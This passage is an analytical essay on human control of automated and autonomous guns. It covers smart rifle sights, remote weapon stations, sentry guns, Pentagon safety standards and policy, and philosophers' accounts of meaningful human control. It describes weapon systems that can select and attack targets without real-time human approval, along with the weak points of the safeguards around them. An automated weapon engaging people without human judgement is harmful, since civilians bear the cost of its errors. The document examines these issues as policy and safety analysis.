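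An applicant can patent a design without building or testing it. Kongsberg does have extensive experience with remote weapon stations. Seapower's *Navy Selects Kongsberg to Help Develop Autonomous Target Recognition* reported that the company had delivered nearly 20,000 of them. It also announced an agreement with a US Navy research centre to demonstrate autonomous target recognition and engagement, using a Kongsberg fire control system that a "robotic operator" can control. The patent uses the same phrase, which suggests a connection, but a planned demonstration doesn't show that anyone has fielded or tested this arrangement of signals.

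### Triggers that wait for a computer

Soldiers already carry rifles on which they permit the shot and a computer times it. Smart Shooter, an Israeli company, makes a rifle sight called SMASH, mainly for shooting at small drones and other moving targets. Janes, a defence publication, reported that the British Army had ordered 500. A follow-on US Army award was worth about $10.7 million, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Expands SMASH 2000LE Fire Control Systems* (2026).

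*This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon* (Cox, 2020) gives a company demonstrator's account of the procedure. The shooter holds down a button while the sight searches for targets and releases it to lock on to one. The shooter then holds the trigger and moves the cross-hairs to the point the sight indicates, and the rifle fires when the computer predicts a hit. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 3000* (2026), a brochure for a newer model, describes much the same sequence. A British soldier who demonstrated the sight for Janes also said that it releases the trigger only if an optimum shot is possible. The American TrackingPoint rifle delayed its shots in a similar way. SMASH users can turn the delay off, and Task & Purpose (2026) reported that the US Marines' version can be unlocked to let shooters fire at will.

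The part that delays the shot sits in a replacement grip. Smart Shooter's *SMASH 2000 PLUS* (2022) lists it as the "Fire Block Mechanism", and the 2026 brochure lists a "Fire Timing Mechanism". A patent summarised in Gun Claims' *Firearm trigger control device* (2025) shows how such a part might work. A stop limits how far the trigger can move, and the device releases the trigger when the computer signals the right moment. The shooter, who is still pulling, can then presumably complete the pull.

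If SMASH works like this, its stop lets the computer block a person from firing, the reverse of a physical interlock such as a palm switch, which lets a person block the computer. A software error could delay a shot or release it at a bad moment, but it couldn't fire the rifle unless someone was pulling the trigger. The older rifle project that von Wahlde recalled lacked that protection because a solenoid pulled the trigger.

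A newer design gives the gunner two triggers. Gun Claims' *Dual trigger weapon control system with integrated manual and assisted targeting* (2026) summarises US patent 12566047, which covers a gun held in a cradle rather than a shoulder rifle. The first trigger fires the gun directly. The second starts a program that compares where the gun is pointing with where it should point, and fires the gun when the two are close enough.

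The inventors explained their reasons in an earlier patent with almost the same claims, *Weapon control system with integrated manual and assisted targeting* (2024). They had in mind machine guns on boats, helicopters and vehicles, which move so unpredictably that the gunner's corrections are out of date before the gunner can make them. A target walking at two miles an hour also moves about 50 centimetres while a machine-gun bullet travels 500 metres. A computer can wait to fire until the gun is correctly aimed, allowing for both movements, and can fire again the next time this happens if the gunner keeps holding the second trigger.

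The inventors criticised single-trigger sights because the shooter has to switch off the assistance before firing normally. In their own design, the first trigger always fires the weapon normally, so a gunner who sees the assisted shots missing can take over at once.

This convenience reduces safety. The second trigger works through an actuator, such as a solenoid, that can fire the gun without force from the gunner's finger. In the patent's main claim, the second trigger activates the "firing control logic", and the controller then signals the actuator. Unless the builder also puts a contact in the actuator's power supply, the trigger limits firing only through software.

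### What the operator's act settles

The designs differ in how much the operator decides with the last physical act before a shot.

| Weapon | Last human act | Who or what sets the moment | What ties the shot to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS gun, as described in 2019 | Squeezing the palm switch and pulling the trigger | The gunner | ATLAS's aim and the gunner's view through the sight |
| Kongsberg robot, level 4 | Switching on ARM after a request | The robot's computer | The robot's unbroken track |
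| Kongsberg robot, level 5 | Giving permission in advance | The robot's computer | The robot's rules and its classification of the target |
| SMASH with its assistance on | Holding the trigger | The sight's computer | The shooter's lock and aim, and the sight's tracking |
| Cradle-mounted gun, second trigger | Holding the trigger | The gun's controller | The gunner's aim and the controller's calculation |

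In every row, the operator's act permits a shot but does not guarantee one. With ATLAS, the act also determines the timing of any shot. With SMASH, the shooter sets the period in which the weapon can fire and can end it by releasing the trigger. The operator of a level 4 robot can also withdraw permission, but must do so remotely and perhaps without live video.

None of the human actions in the table guarantees that the bullet will hit the intended target. Smart Shooter claims in its 2022 brochure that SMASH avoids collateral damage "by only hitting designated targets". But in a sample test in the same brochure, shooters using SMASH hit a moving target at 100 metres with 80% of their first rounds and missed with the other 20%. The brochure reports a hit rate of 20% or less for an ordinary red-dot sight.

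Timing and targeting are also hard to separate when people stand close together. Smart Shooter has promoted SMASH for shooting at a criminal hiding behind a hostage. The shooter selects the target and pulls the trigger, and the computer makes what the company calls "the split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire". If the two people are struggling, a difference of a fraction of a second in the computer's timing may determine which of them the bullet hits.

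## The case for software limits on what a weapon may engage

A squeezed palm switch, like the ARM signal in Kongsberg's level 4 design, permits a shot without specifying the target, so it permits the shot whether the gun is pointing at a tank, a bus or the gunner's own patrol.

Supporters of software limits point out that a program can check where the gun is pointing, what the target looks like, who is nearby and how long ago the operator approved the shot. It can then refuse a shot that a person wrongly ordered. Bruce Jette's hope that a machine might make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier depends on such rules.

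Armed forces already rely on such rules in missiles, because nobody can hold down a switch on a weapon in flight. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports in its survey *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) that the operators of a few missiles assign an area to search instead of a particular target. They judge beforehand whether the missile might hit friendly forces or civilians there, and set its altitude and a minimum flight time. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone then attacks only armoured vehicles, and can reportedly recognise buses, cars and buildings in its radar images as invalid targets. Norway's Naval Strike Missile and Joint Strike Missile attack ships, which they identify by comparing infrared images with models that operators make from photographs.

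Kongsberg, which also makes these two missiles, says the chance that they will attack a civilian ship by mistake is close to zero. This estimate comes from the manufacturer, and ships are easier to identify than people. A frigate's shape hardly changes, and navies can photograph it in advance, whereas a soldier and a farmer may look much the same in an infrared image.

### Inputs, rules and errors

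Each software limit depends on its input, and bad input can defeat it even when the code is perfect.

| Limit | Input | Rule | Error that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The gun's position and heading, the range to the target and a map | Refuse if the target or the line of fire is outside the permitted area | A false satellite position, a wrong heading or a misdrawn boundary |
| Time | A clock | Refuse outside the permitted hours | A wrong clock, or a ceasefire that starts before the permission ends |
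| Target type | Camera, infrared or radar images | Refuse unless the target closely matches a permitted class | A decoy, or a harmless object that resembles the permitted class |
| Friendly forces | Positions that friendly units transmit | Refuse if a unit is too near the target or the line of fire | A late, wrong or missing report |
| Age of the approval | The time of the approval and the history of the track | Refuse if the approval is too old or the track has broken | Clocks that disagree, or a tracker that drifts undetected to another object |

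Small errors in the gun's heading matter more at long range. If the heading is wrong by one degree, the software misplaces an aim point 800 metres away by about 14 metres, so a target just outside the boundary may seem to be inside. A 7.62 mm machine-gun bullet that misses can also travel more than three kilometres, so a rule that checks only the target's position could still let the gun hit a village behind the target.

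Limits on place and time also protect people only if they are tight. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) that weapons with autonomous functions were becoming able to cover larger areas for longer, and potentially to attack more complex or changeable types of target. A software limit that confines a weapon to an area the size of a province rules out very little.

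Combining limits can make up for the weakness of each. Suppose that image-recognition software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one. Beside a road that carries 400 civilian vehicles a day, it would make two mistakes a day. If a limit on place confines the gun's fire to a fenced strip that only four civilian vehicles enter each day, the same software would make about one mistake every 50 days. Like the calculations for safety barriers, this assumes that the errors are independent, but fog could both make a driver miss the fence and blur the vehicle's image.

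The limit on friendly forces protects only people who transmit their positions, which civilians don't. Programmers also have to decide what happens when an input is missing. If the rule is "refuse when a friendly unit is near", a broken radio receiver makes the area look empty and the gun can fire. If the rule is "fire only when every unit has reported in the past five seconds and none is near", the same fault stops the gun. Like a switch that opens when its wiring fails, the second rule can leave a crew under attack unable to fire.

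An expiry time for approvals, such as the one in Kongsberg's level 4 design, works properly only if the clock that timestamps an approval agrees with the clock that measures its age. The first may be in the operator's panel and the second in the robot. If the robot's clock is two seconds behind the panel's, the approval lasts two seconds too long. Kongsberg's earlier weapon station avoids this problem for switch positions by checking the panel's replies against the station's own timestamps.

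Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed putting many of these checks into a single digital key. Each time the weapon's sensors detect a target, its software generates a time-stamped key. The key records the target's position, behaviour and apparent status (hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined), and which friendly systems are nearby. The software then compares the key with a set of rules. One rule forbids the attack, another prompts a human operator to carry it out, and a third allows an attack that someone programmed in advance. If a key triggers more than one rule, the software cancels any pending action and waits for a new key.

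It is sensible to treat a conflict between rules as a reason not to fire, but some of Musandu's rules start attacks instead of preventing them. One responds to hostile action by attacking its source. His scheme is only a proposal, but it shows that code that can block a shot may also be able to initiate one, which the contacts of a palm switch can't do.

### A shot that the software rightly refuses

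In a hypothetical case, a machine gun on a remote weapon station guards a camp against drones. A hostile drone 600 metres from the gun is crossing to the right at 15 metres per second, at about the height of a truck. A friendly truck stands 400 metres from the gun and 10 degrees to the right of the drone. The operator approves the drone as a target, then squeezes and holds the palm switch while the gun follows the drone and fires.

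The truck transmits its position, and the software has a rule against firing within 3 degrees of a friendly unit. After about five seconds, the drone has moved 74 metres and the gun has turned 7 degrees, so the line of fire has reached the edge of the forbidden zone. The software stops the trigger signal. Just over four seconds later, the drone leaves the far side of the zone and the gun can fire again.

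The operator keeps the palm switch closed throughout and has done nothing wrong, since the drone is hostile and the approval is only seconds old. But if the camera shows a view 5 degrees wide with the drone in the middle, the truck appears on the screen only when it is 2.5 degrees away, about a third of a second after the software has stopped the gun. Without the software limit, the line of fire would take more than a second and a half to reach the truck, so a quick operator might still let go in time, but one who was concentrating on the drone might not.

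This works only if the software has the truck's correct position. At 400 metres, 3 degrees is a margin of about 21 metres. If the truck is driving at 10 metres per second and its last report is five seconds old, it could be 50 metres from its reported position and well outside the protected zone. The designer could widen the zone as the report ages. A five-second-old report would then need a margin of 71 metres, or about 10 degrees, which would block the gun from the start. That would protect the truck from the gun but leave the camp without its defence against the drone for several seconds.

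### Bullfrog

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a robotic gun mount whose maker cites software as the safeguard against autonomous firing. The maker, Allen Control Systems of Austin, Texas, announced that the Marines would add it to L-MADIS, a mobile system for defending troops against drones. L-MADIS uses two small all-terrain vehicles, one for command and one for electronic warfare equipment (Breaking Defense, 2026). TechSpot put the initial prototype contract at $6.2 million, but *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* (Roaten) had reported that the amount was undisclosed.

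Bullfrog is attractive largely because its ammunition is cheap. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reported that American forces in the war with Iran have used interceptors that can cost around $4 million against drones that can cost around $35,000. Allen Control Systems claims that Bullfrog can destroy a drone for as little as $10.

Bullfrog weighs about 300 pounds and carries a standard M240 machine gun, which fires up to 850 rounds a minute and has an effective range of about 800 metres. Its software detects, identifies and tracks a target by itself, then presents it to an operator for approval to fire. Mathews (2025), who toured the company's showroom for Fortune, similarly described software that finds and aims at drones so that a human can shoot them.

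The company markets the gun for use against drones, but TechSpot noted that the company's own footage shows Bullfrog switching from targets in the air to ones on the ground. The company then told The Register, a technology news site, that Bullfrog can identify and target people but can't engage them without human oversight. A representative said it had "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets", including human combatants.

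This assurance is harder to check than the one Bob Stephan gave for ATLAS. Stephan named the palm switch, but the Bullfrog statement doesn't specify a part, what the protections check, or who can alter them. TechSpot described no hardware barrier in the gun, though this is weak evidence that none exists, because arms makers rarely publish their wiring. The public description doesn't show whether the operator's approval closes a relay in the firing circuit or only changes a value that the software reads.

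It is also unclear how much shooting one approval allows. The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* described autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, with an operator authorising every engagement in both. Nobody can approve 14 rounds a second one at a time, so although TechSpot wrote that a person authorises each shot, an approval must cover at least a burst, and might cover every burst until the drone falls. If the tracker loses that drone and picks up another, whether the gun needs a new approval would depend on a limit on the approval's age or on breaks in the track.

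### Super aEgis II

The South Korean company DODAAM reportedly added safeguards to its Super aEgis II sentry gun because customers asked for them. According to SIPRI, DODAAM originally designed the gun to detect, warn and shoot people entirely by itself. SIPRI, relying on a 2015 BBC report, says prospective buyers worried that the gun might make mistakes, so the company revised it to offer three modes. In the first, an operator must enter a password to unlock firing and then give a manual input that permits the gun to shoot. In the second, a person supervises the gun and can override it. In the third, the gun works without real-time supervision. DODAAM said all its users had chosen the first mode.

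The password restricts who can fire the gun. A palm switch can't do this, because it closes for an intruder as readily as for a trained gunner. SIPRI did not specify whether the manual input acts through hardware or only through software. But the third mode does not need that input, so the company evidently built the gun to be able to fire without it. The customers' safeguard therefore depended at least partly on the gun's settings.

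Sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, and SIPRI concluded that they can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, so they also lack one of the most important limits. However, an older South Korean model, the SGR-A1, could reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, and the Super aEgis II can sense explosives under a person's outer clothing.

Lawyers disagree about whether an army could lawfully leave such a gun in its fully autonomous mode. Some argue that it never could, because the gun can't identify civilians or judge whether the harm to them would be excessive. Others think it could where the army can reasonably assume there are no civilians and the circumstances make the use of force proportionate. This second view relies on limiting where the gun is used, since the gun has no limit on the types of target it may engage. That is reasonable for a border strip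 only while the strip stays sealed.

Accounts conflict on where the gun is used. SIPRI reported in 2017 that the Korean armistice bars weapons from the demilitarised zone and that no such gun had ever stood there. DODAAM had reportedly exported some to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* mentioned reported tests in the zone, and StrategyPage (2020) reported that South Korea's army had bought most of the guns for use there. SIPRI gives its sources and is probably more reliable, but the army could have installed some after 2017. StrategyPage also reported that an operator normally controls several guns remotely from a building or bunker, which is consistent with DODAAM's claim about the first mode.

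### How the Pentagon grades weapon software

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the Department of Defense's general standard for system safety, specifies how much scrutiny software needs. The grading described here comes from the 2012 text, but the current version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). A technical working group had found 62 gaps in the standard by 2024, according to slides by DeLuca, and an edition F may follow.

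For most hazards, engineers assess risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, any accident that could kill someone is catastrophic, the highest severity, and the risk is still medium even when the probability is below one in a million. MIL-STD-882E says that probability is not a sufficient guide for software, because the chance that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be worked out from historical data. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s, supports this caution.

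The standard therefore grades software by the severity of the possible accident and by how much control the software has over the hardware. The table below lists the three categories in which software has the most control. The standard defines them in general terms, and the guns in the last column are examples.

| Category | Control that the software has | A gun that would probably fit |
|---|---|---|
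| 1. Autonomous | It controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of detecting a fault and intervening safely | The targeting software sends every signal needed to fire, and there is no other barrier |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | The same software, plus a separate device that can detect a fault and cut the firing circuit in time |
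| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | It issues commands that a "control entity" must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition | The software aims, but the gunner must squeeze the palm switch and pull the trigger, and other barriers cover the remaining hazards |

A matrix combines the category and the severity into a criticality index. The index determines the "level of rigor", meaning the analysis and testing tasks the developer must complete. An independent hardware barrier can move the software into a category with less control, which generally reduces the work required, although a fatal shot remains just as severe. Any required tasks the developer leaves undone count towards the weapon's assessed risk, which the appropriate authority must formally accept before the weapon exposes anyone to it.

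So a gun maker has a practical reason to fit a palm switch even if it trusts its own code. But the lower grade should apply only to hazards the switch can stop. The switch can't stop a deliberate shot at the wrong truck, so the software that identifies trucks would need another independent check to qualify for the third category.

The category definitions require independent mechanisms but not metal contacts. Supporters of software limits could reasonably argue that a second computer with its own sensors and power supply is independent enough to count. That argument fails if both computers use the same map or camera, because one bad input would cause errors in both.

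The standard also ranks safety measures by effectiveness. From most to least effective, they are removing the hazard, changing the design to reduce it, adding engineered features or devices, giving warnings, and using procedures and training. A palm switch or an automatic refusal to fire would probably belong to the third rank. In the example of the drone and the truck, a message on the operator's screen would therefore be a weaker safeguard than stopping the gun automatically. The software behind the message might also fall into the second category, because the operator would have to act on it immediately. Most of the measures Don Reago described for ATLAS, such as teaching crews to search with their own eyes, belong to the lowest rank. The standard advises against relying on that rank alone for a hazard that could kill.

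None of this shows how to test target-recognition software adequately. Chris DeLuca, the Department of Defense's director of specialty engineering, acknowledged in *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022) that testing techniques would have to advance to assess the safety and predictability of more autonomous systems.

### Signed updates and logs

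A technician has to open the handle to remove a palm switch, but an update may be enough to remove a software limit. That update could change every gun in a fleet overnight without changing their appearance. With Super aEgis II, selecting a different mode might be enough to remove the limit.

Supporters of software limits can reply that a computer, unlike a pair of contacts, can keep a record of changes. The usual method starts with a signed update. The developer runs the program through a hash function, which converts a file of any size into a short number. Changing even one character of the program produces a different number. The developer signs the number with a secret key, and the weapon stores a matching public key that can verify a signature but can't create one. When an update arrives, the weapon calculates the number, checks it against the signature and rejects the program if the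 two don't match. Repeating the check each time the weapon starts can catch a program altered after installation.

The signature has to cover the limit's data as well as its code. An unaltered program will permit fire into a village if somebody has moved the boundary on its map. The weapon also needs to reject outdated versions, because an old program with looser limits still has a valid signature.

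Commanders may have to redraw a boundary within minutes, so someone in the field will need a key to change the map. An army could require two signatures for such a change, perhaps from the commander and a safety officer, much as the Pentagon's safety guides require two independent messages before a robot fires. That would make careless or unauthorised changes less likely, but it would slow urgent ones.

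A log records each update, change of settings, approval and refusal. To make the log hard to rewrite, the software can include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. Anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate all the later hashes, and the altered log will no longer match a copy stored elsewhere. Musandu wanted the keys in his design to serve partly as a black box for investigating malfunctions. In the example of the drone and the truck, investigators could see from the log that the operator held the switch throughout and that the software withheld the trigger signal for four seconds.

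With these methods, changes to code need not be silent, but the weapon's owner can still make them. A valid signature proves that someone with the key approved a program, but the program may still be unsafe, and an army that holds the key can sign a version with no limits. The log would record that update accurately, but the army could decide who reads the log.

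## The case that human control lies in the judgement and not in the switch

A palm switch prevents a gun from firing until a person presses it, and a software limit can block some of the shots that the person permits. Neither ensures that the person has thought about the target. Critics of military AI conclude that pressing a switch to approve a machine's proposal is too little control. US policy and some writers on autonomous weapons hold instead that people can exercise judgement earlier, so they do not always need to press a switch for each shot.

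Long before AI, artillery crews separated firing the weapon from judging whether to fire it. The soldier who fires a howitzer usually can't see the target. An observer has found it, other soldiers have calculated the aim, and a commander has approved the attack. The soldier at the gun can stop the shot by refusing to fire, but knows almost nothing that would help them decide whether to refuse.

### Russell and Sharkey on the final press

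Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, was the most prominent public critic of ATLAS in 2019. He told Breaking Defense that the Army could easily eliminate the approval step. He also saw a danger if the Army kept it, because when the software does nearly all the work, automation bias may reduce the gunner's role to pressing whatever button the software recommends.

Russell wanted crews to look for targets actively instead of waiting for the machine to identify them, because a person understands the overall situation much better than the machine does. His example was a truck stop parking lot, where different vehicles and people move unpredictably and close together. A gunner who has watched the lot for ten minutes may have seen a driver climb down from a truck and go to buy coffee, while one who looks up only when the software highlights the truck just sees someone walking away from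 it.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Army Technology that meaningful human control requires a person to deliberate before every attack on whether the potential targets are legitimate. The power to veto the weapon's choice of target does not meet this requirement on its own.

Unlike a gun with a palm switch, a weapon subject to a veto fires if the operator does nothing. Sharkey's objection to vetoes therefore doesn't apply to ATLAS as the Army described it, because the gunner has to act before every shot. His demand for deliberation does apply, since a gunner can squeeze a handle and pull a trigger without deliberating. Sharkey was reacting to the word "veto" in an account of Directive 3000.09, whose policy section doesn't contain the word.

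### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The January 2023 edition of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that allow "commanders and operators" to exercise appropriate judgement. The judgement could therefore come from a commander who approved the attack hours earlier and many miles away, and the policy section does not require approval for each shot. The Army described a stricter practice in 2019, when its undersecretary, Ryan McCarthy, told Breaking Defense that Army policy was to have a human in the loop because a human can understand context.

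Interlocks come under the directive's general rules on safety. Hardware and software must have "appropriate" safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. The directive refers designers to MIL-STD-882E, which gives them a reason to fit a palm switch but doesn't require one. The anti-tamper rule is aimed at interference by unauthorised parties, so it would cover an intruder who rewires a gun but probably not an army that orders its own technicians to do so.

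Testing also has to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A robot that can't keep to these limits and has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it would have to stop. Losing the link doesn't trigger this requirement by itself, so a robot that loses contact while still inside its permitted area and time could apparently continue.

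A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so if it chose new ones after losing contact with the operator, it would be acting as an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon that loses contact could continue to select its own targets within its limits.

That distinction also determines who must approve the design. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and from three again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or robots against fast or massed attacks, provided they select only objects, not people, as targets.

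This review therefore depends on who selects the target, not on whether the operator uses a palm switch or a touchscreen. If the Army altered ATLAS to select targets and fire by itself, it would count under the directive as an autonomous weapon made from a non-autonomous one and would need both rounds of approval.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new edition of the directive within 90 days of June 5 and requires a review every year. CSIS pointed out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline was September 3, but no new edition seems to have been announced by early October, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

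In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the haste and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, so that the United States would lose access to bases abroad. He also asked how the new edition would prevent friendly fire caused by AI software's targeting recommendations. That question is close to Russell's worry, because a person may still fire the weapon in such cases.

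The Pentagon had already approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the doctrine describes a human initiating actions in current practice, and envisages future systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since the official described present systems and the doctrine's new chapter concerns future ones. But if AI initiated the actions, a person might no longer prevent an attack by doing nothing.

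### Judgement before activation

Deveraux (2026) argues in *A Human-Centric Framework* that the debate has focused too much on the last steps of a strike. People design a weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so in his view a human is always in the loop. He wants the Pentagon to define how people should make those decisions, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after activation. The US Army War College published the monograph, but it doesn't represent official policy.

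He complains that Directive 3000.09 covers development in detail but gives commanders little guidance on use. It uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times, he notes, without specifying what a commander must do. He prefers a standard from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Under it, a commander exercises appropriate judgement if the weapon's use follows directly from a person's deliberate choice to make a lawful attack. Work thought that direct control over every part of an engagement would be impractical and would overburden operators in combat.

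Deveraux proposes four sets of rules to make this workable:

- **Certification.** Operators would earn a formal qualification through classroom study and simulated missions, much as the Army already trains the observers who direct fire from other services.
- **Authority.** The level of command that may release a weapon would depend on the weapon and the theatre. A division might control one that operates deep in enemy territory, and a battalion a less controversial one.
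- **Restrictions.** Planners would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, types of target and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
- **Accountability.** The military would investigate unintended engagements and might record them in a database, as it does for aviation accidents.

Under these rules, lawful planning by a trained staff would count as the required judgement. A US paper for the United Nations talks in 2018 gave the example of a commander who confines an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, and likened this to an artillery attack on the same ground. The commander has judged that everything in the area belongs to a military objective, so it matters less which targets the weapon selects there.

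Deveraux weakens his case by defining the loop so broadly that no weapon could ever be outside human control. A careless commander who releases a weapon over a city has also chosen when and where to use it, so by that definition his attack is under human control, just like the attack on the headquarters. Deveraux's four sets of rules distinguish the two attacks without relying on the definition.

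Deveraux also quotes the philosophers Leonard Kahn and Robert Sparrow, who doubt that software can reliably identify combatants or legitimate targets. He answers that software could look for typical signs of a fighter, such as a weapon, an enemy uniform and presence in an enemy-controlled area. If that proves inadequate, policy could forbid autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Either way, the commander's judgement controls firing only through software limits, so it is subject to software errors. For example, an order to attack only tracked vehicles does little good if the program mistakes a bulldozer for a tank.

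In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) gives a different reason for deciding early. She argues that soldiers can speed up practised reactions, up to a point, but can't speed up careful reasoning. She therefore proposes an "advance control directive", in which responsible people decide beforehand what a weapon may do. It is modelled on the advance care directive, which records what medical treatment a patient would want if no longer able to choose.

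Commanders would prepare by working with the system in simulation. The simulation would slow down a weapon that acts too fast to follow, so that people could work through each decision, and speed up one that spends weeks doing very little, so that they could stay attentive. This would help establish commanders' responsibility, because people are generally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee.

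The medical comparison has limits. A patient decides about their own body, whereas a commander's directive governs attacks on other people. A doctor can also notice that the patient's condition isn't the one the document anticipated. A weapon would need software to do this, and it is difficult to specify how to detect a situation that nobody has foreseen.

### What would make control meaningful

"Meaningful human control" became a common phrase in treaty talks partly because states could agree on it without agreeing on what it required. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, try to specify what it requires. They derive three roles for the human from the laws of war, criminal law and the idea of human dignity.

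The human who controls a weapon has three roles. The first is to be a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. The second is to be an "accountability attractor", whom a court could hold criminally responsible if the weapon broke international law. The third is to be a "moral agency enactor", who ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and property.

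A palm switch serves these roles unevenly. It lets a gunner act as a fail-safe, but only against mistakes that the gunner notices. It helps establish who fired, but a gunner misled by the software could plausibly deny knowing that the target was civilian or intending to hit a civilian target. It also ensures that a moral agent takes part in the shot, but not that the agent decides whether to fire.

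A definition that they take from another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, makes the weakness more precise. A person controls an outcome if there is an order that satisfies two conditions:

1. If the person gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations.
2. If the person does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

If the outcome is "the gun hits the enemy truck" and the order is the gunner's squeeze and trigger pull, a working interlock meets the second condition, because the gun can't fire without the gunner's action. It doesn't help meet the first, because if the software sometimes puts the cross-hairs on a civilian truck, the same order will sometimes produce a different outcome. Control in Himmelreich's sense requires either a gunner who can recognise those cases or software that doesn't produce them.

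Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt Sharkey's five-level scale, which runs from the most human control to the least and is numbered differently from Kongsberg's. The example weapons in the table fit the levels only approximately.

| Level | Who does what | Example | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | M1 crew working by hand | By default |
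| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | ATLAS | By default |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve it | Kongsberg's robot at the company's level 4 | If states agree, for planned attacks on known targets, or in places without civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | Super aEgis II with supervision | If states agree, for purely defensive weapons that attack only objects |
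| 5 | A program selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand | Super aEgis II without supervision | Not allowed, unless the area and time are extremely narrow |

The same palm switch and trigger could be used at levels 1, 2 and 3, whether the gunner found the target, picked it from a list or accepted the only one offered. Even levels 2 and 3 can be hard to distinguish in practice. If ATLAS lists a single object, the crew can still search for others, but a crew in a hurry is in effect accepting or rejecting one proposal.

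A robot with an approval switch would therefore fail the default rule if its software chose the target. The rule is stricter than the Pentagon's policy, and it may be too strict for some weapons. If a robot proposes firing at an incoming drone over an empty field, the operator has one simple question to answer, and a list of alternatives would add little. The two scholars would allow exceptions for such cases, depending on the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's abilities, but they want states to agree on each exception first.

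### How long a judgement stays good

The scholars object to judgement in advance mainly because the situation may change. They direct the objection at the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which treats commanders' decisions during planning as sufficient control, but it applies equally to Deveraux. They accept that planning can work for targets that commanders know about and can map with reasonable certainty. It works poorly for targets that turn up during the mission, especially where civilians live.

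One example is Israel's Harpy NG, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to attack. A commander may have correctly judged at takeoff that the area held no civilians, but six hours later the enemy may have driven a mobile radar up to a school.

A simple model shows how quickly a judgement can go out of date. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is

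1 − e^(−*t*/10).

The chance is about 0.3% for a missile that arrives two minutes after the commander's decision and about 59% for a weapon that searches for nine hours. The commander might have judged equally carefully in both cases, so the time limit is one of the most important entries in Deveraux's checklist. He doesn't propose a figure, and even two minutes could be too long on a busy road.

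The Brimstone missile's history gives the objection some practical support. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that an earlier version could work only in its autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force could already choose the search area, but for that campaign it had the missiles modified so that a person could also select the target with a laser.

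Supporters of advance judgement have a reasonable answer about responsibility. Susanne Burri, a philosopher whom the two scholars discuss, argues that a conscientious commander deploys such weapons only where the weapons can identify conditions enough to make killing morally permissible. A commander who uses them elsewhere is to blame for the results. This answer is convincing when the danger was obvious beforehand, but less so when the software makes an error nobody could have predicted, because the commander could then claim, perhaps truthfully, to have taken every sensible precaution.

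### Whether a press carries a decision

A person who approves each shot can use information that wasn't available during planning, but only if they look. Automation bias can lead them to accept a wrong suggestion or miss something the software didn't point out. A gunner might fire at a civilian truck because ATLAS highlighted it, or fire at a real enemy vehicle without noticing the family standing behind it.

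Suppose targeting software proposes 1,000 vehicles as targets, and 20 of them are civilian. One gunner examines every proposal and recognises 90% of the civilian vehicles. Another, equally skilled, examines only 30% of the proposals and accepts the rest. Neither rejects a real target.

| | Gunner who examines every proposal | Gunner who examines 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles rejected | 18 | About 5 |
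| Civilian vehicles fired at | 2 | About 15 |
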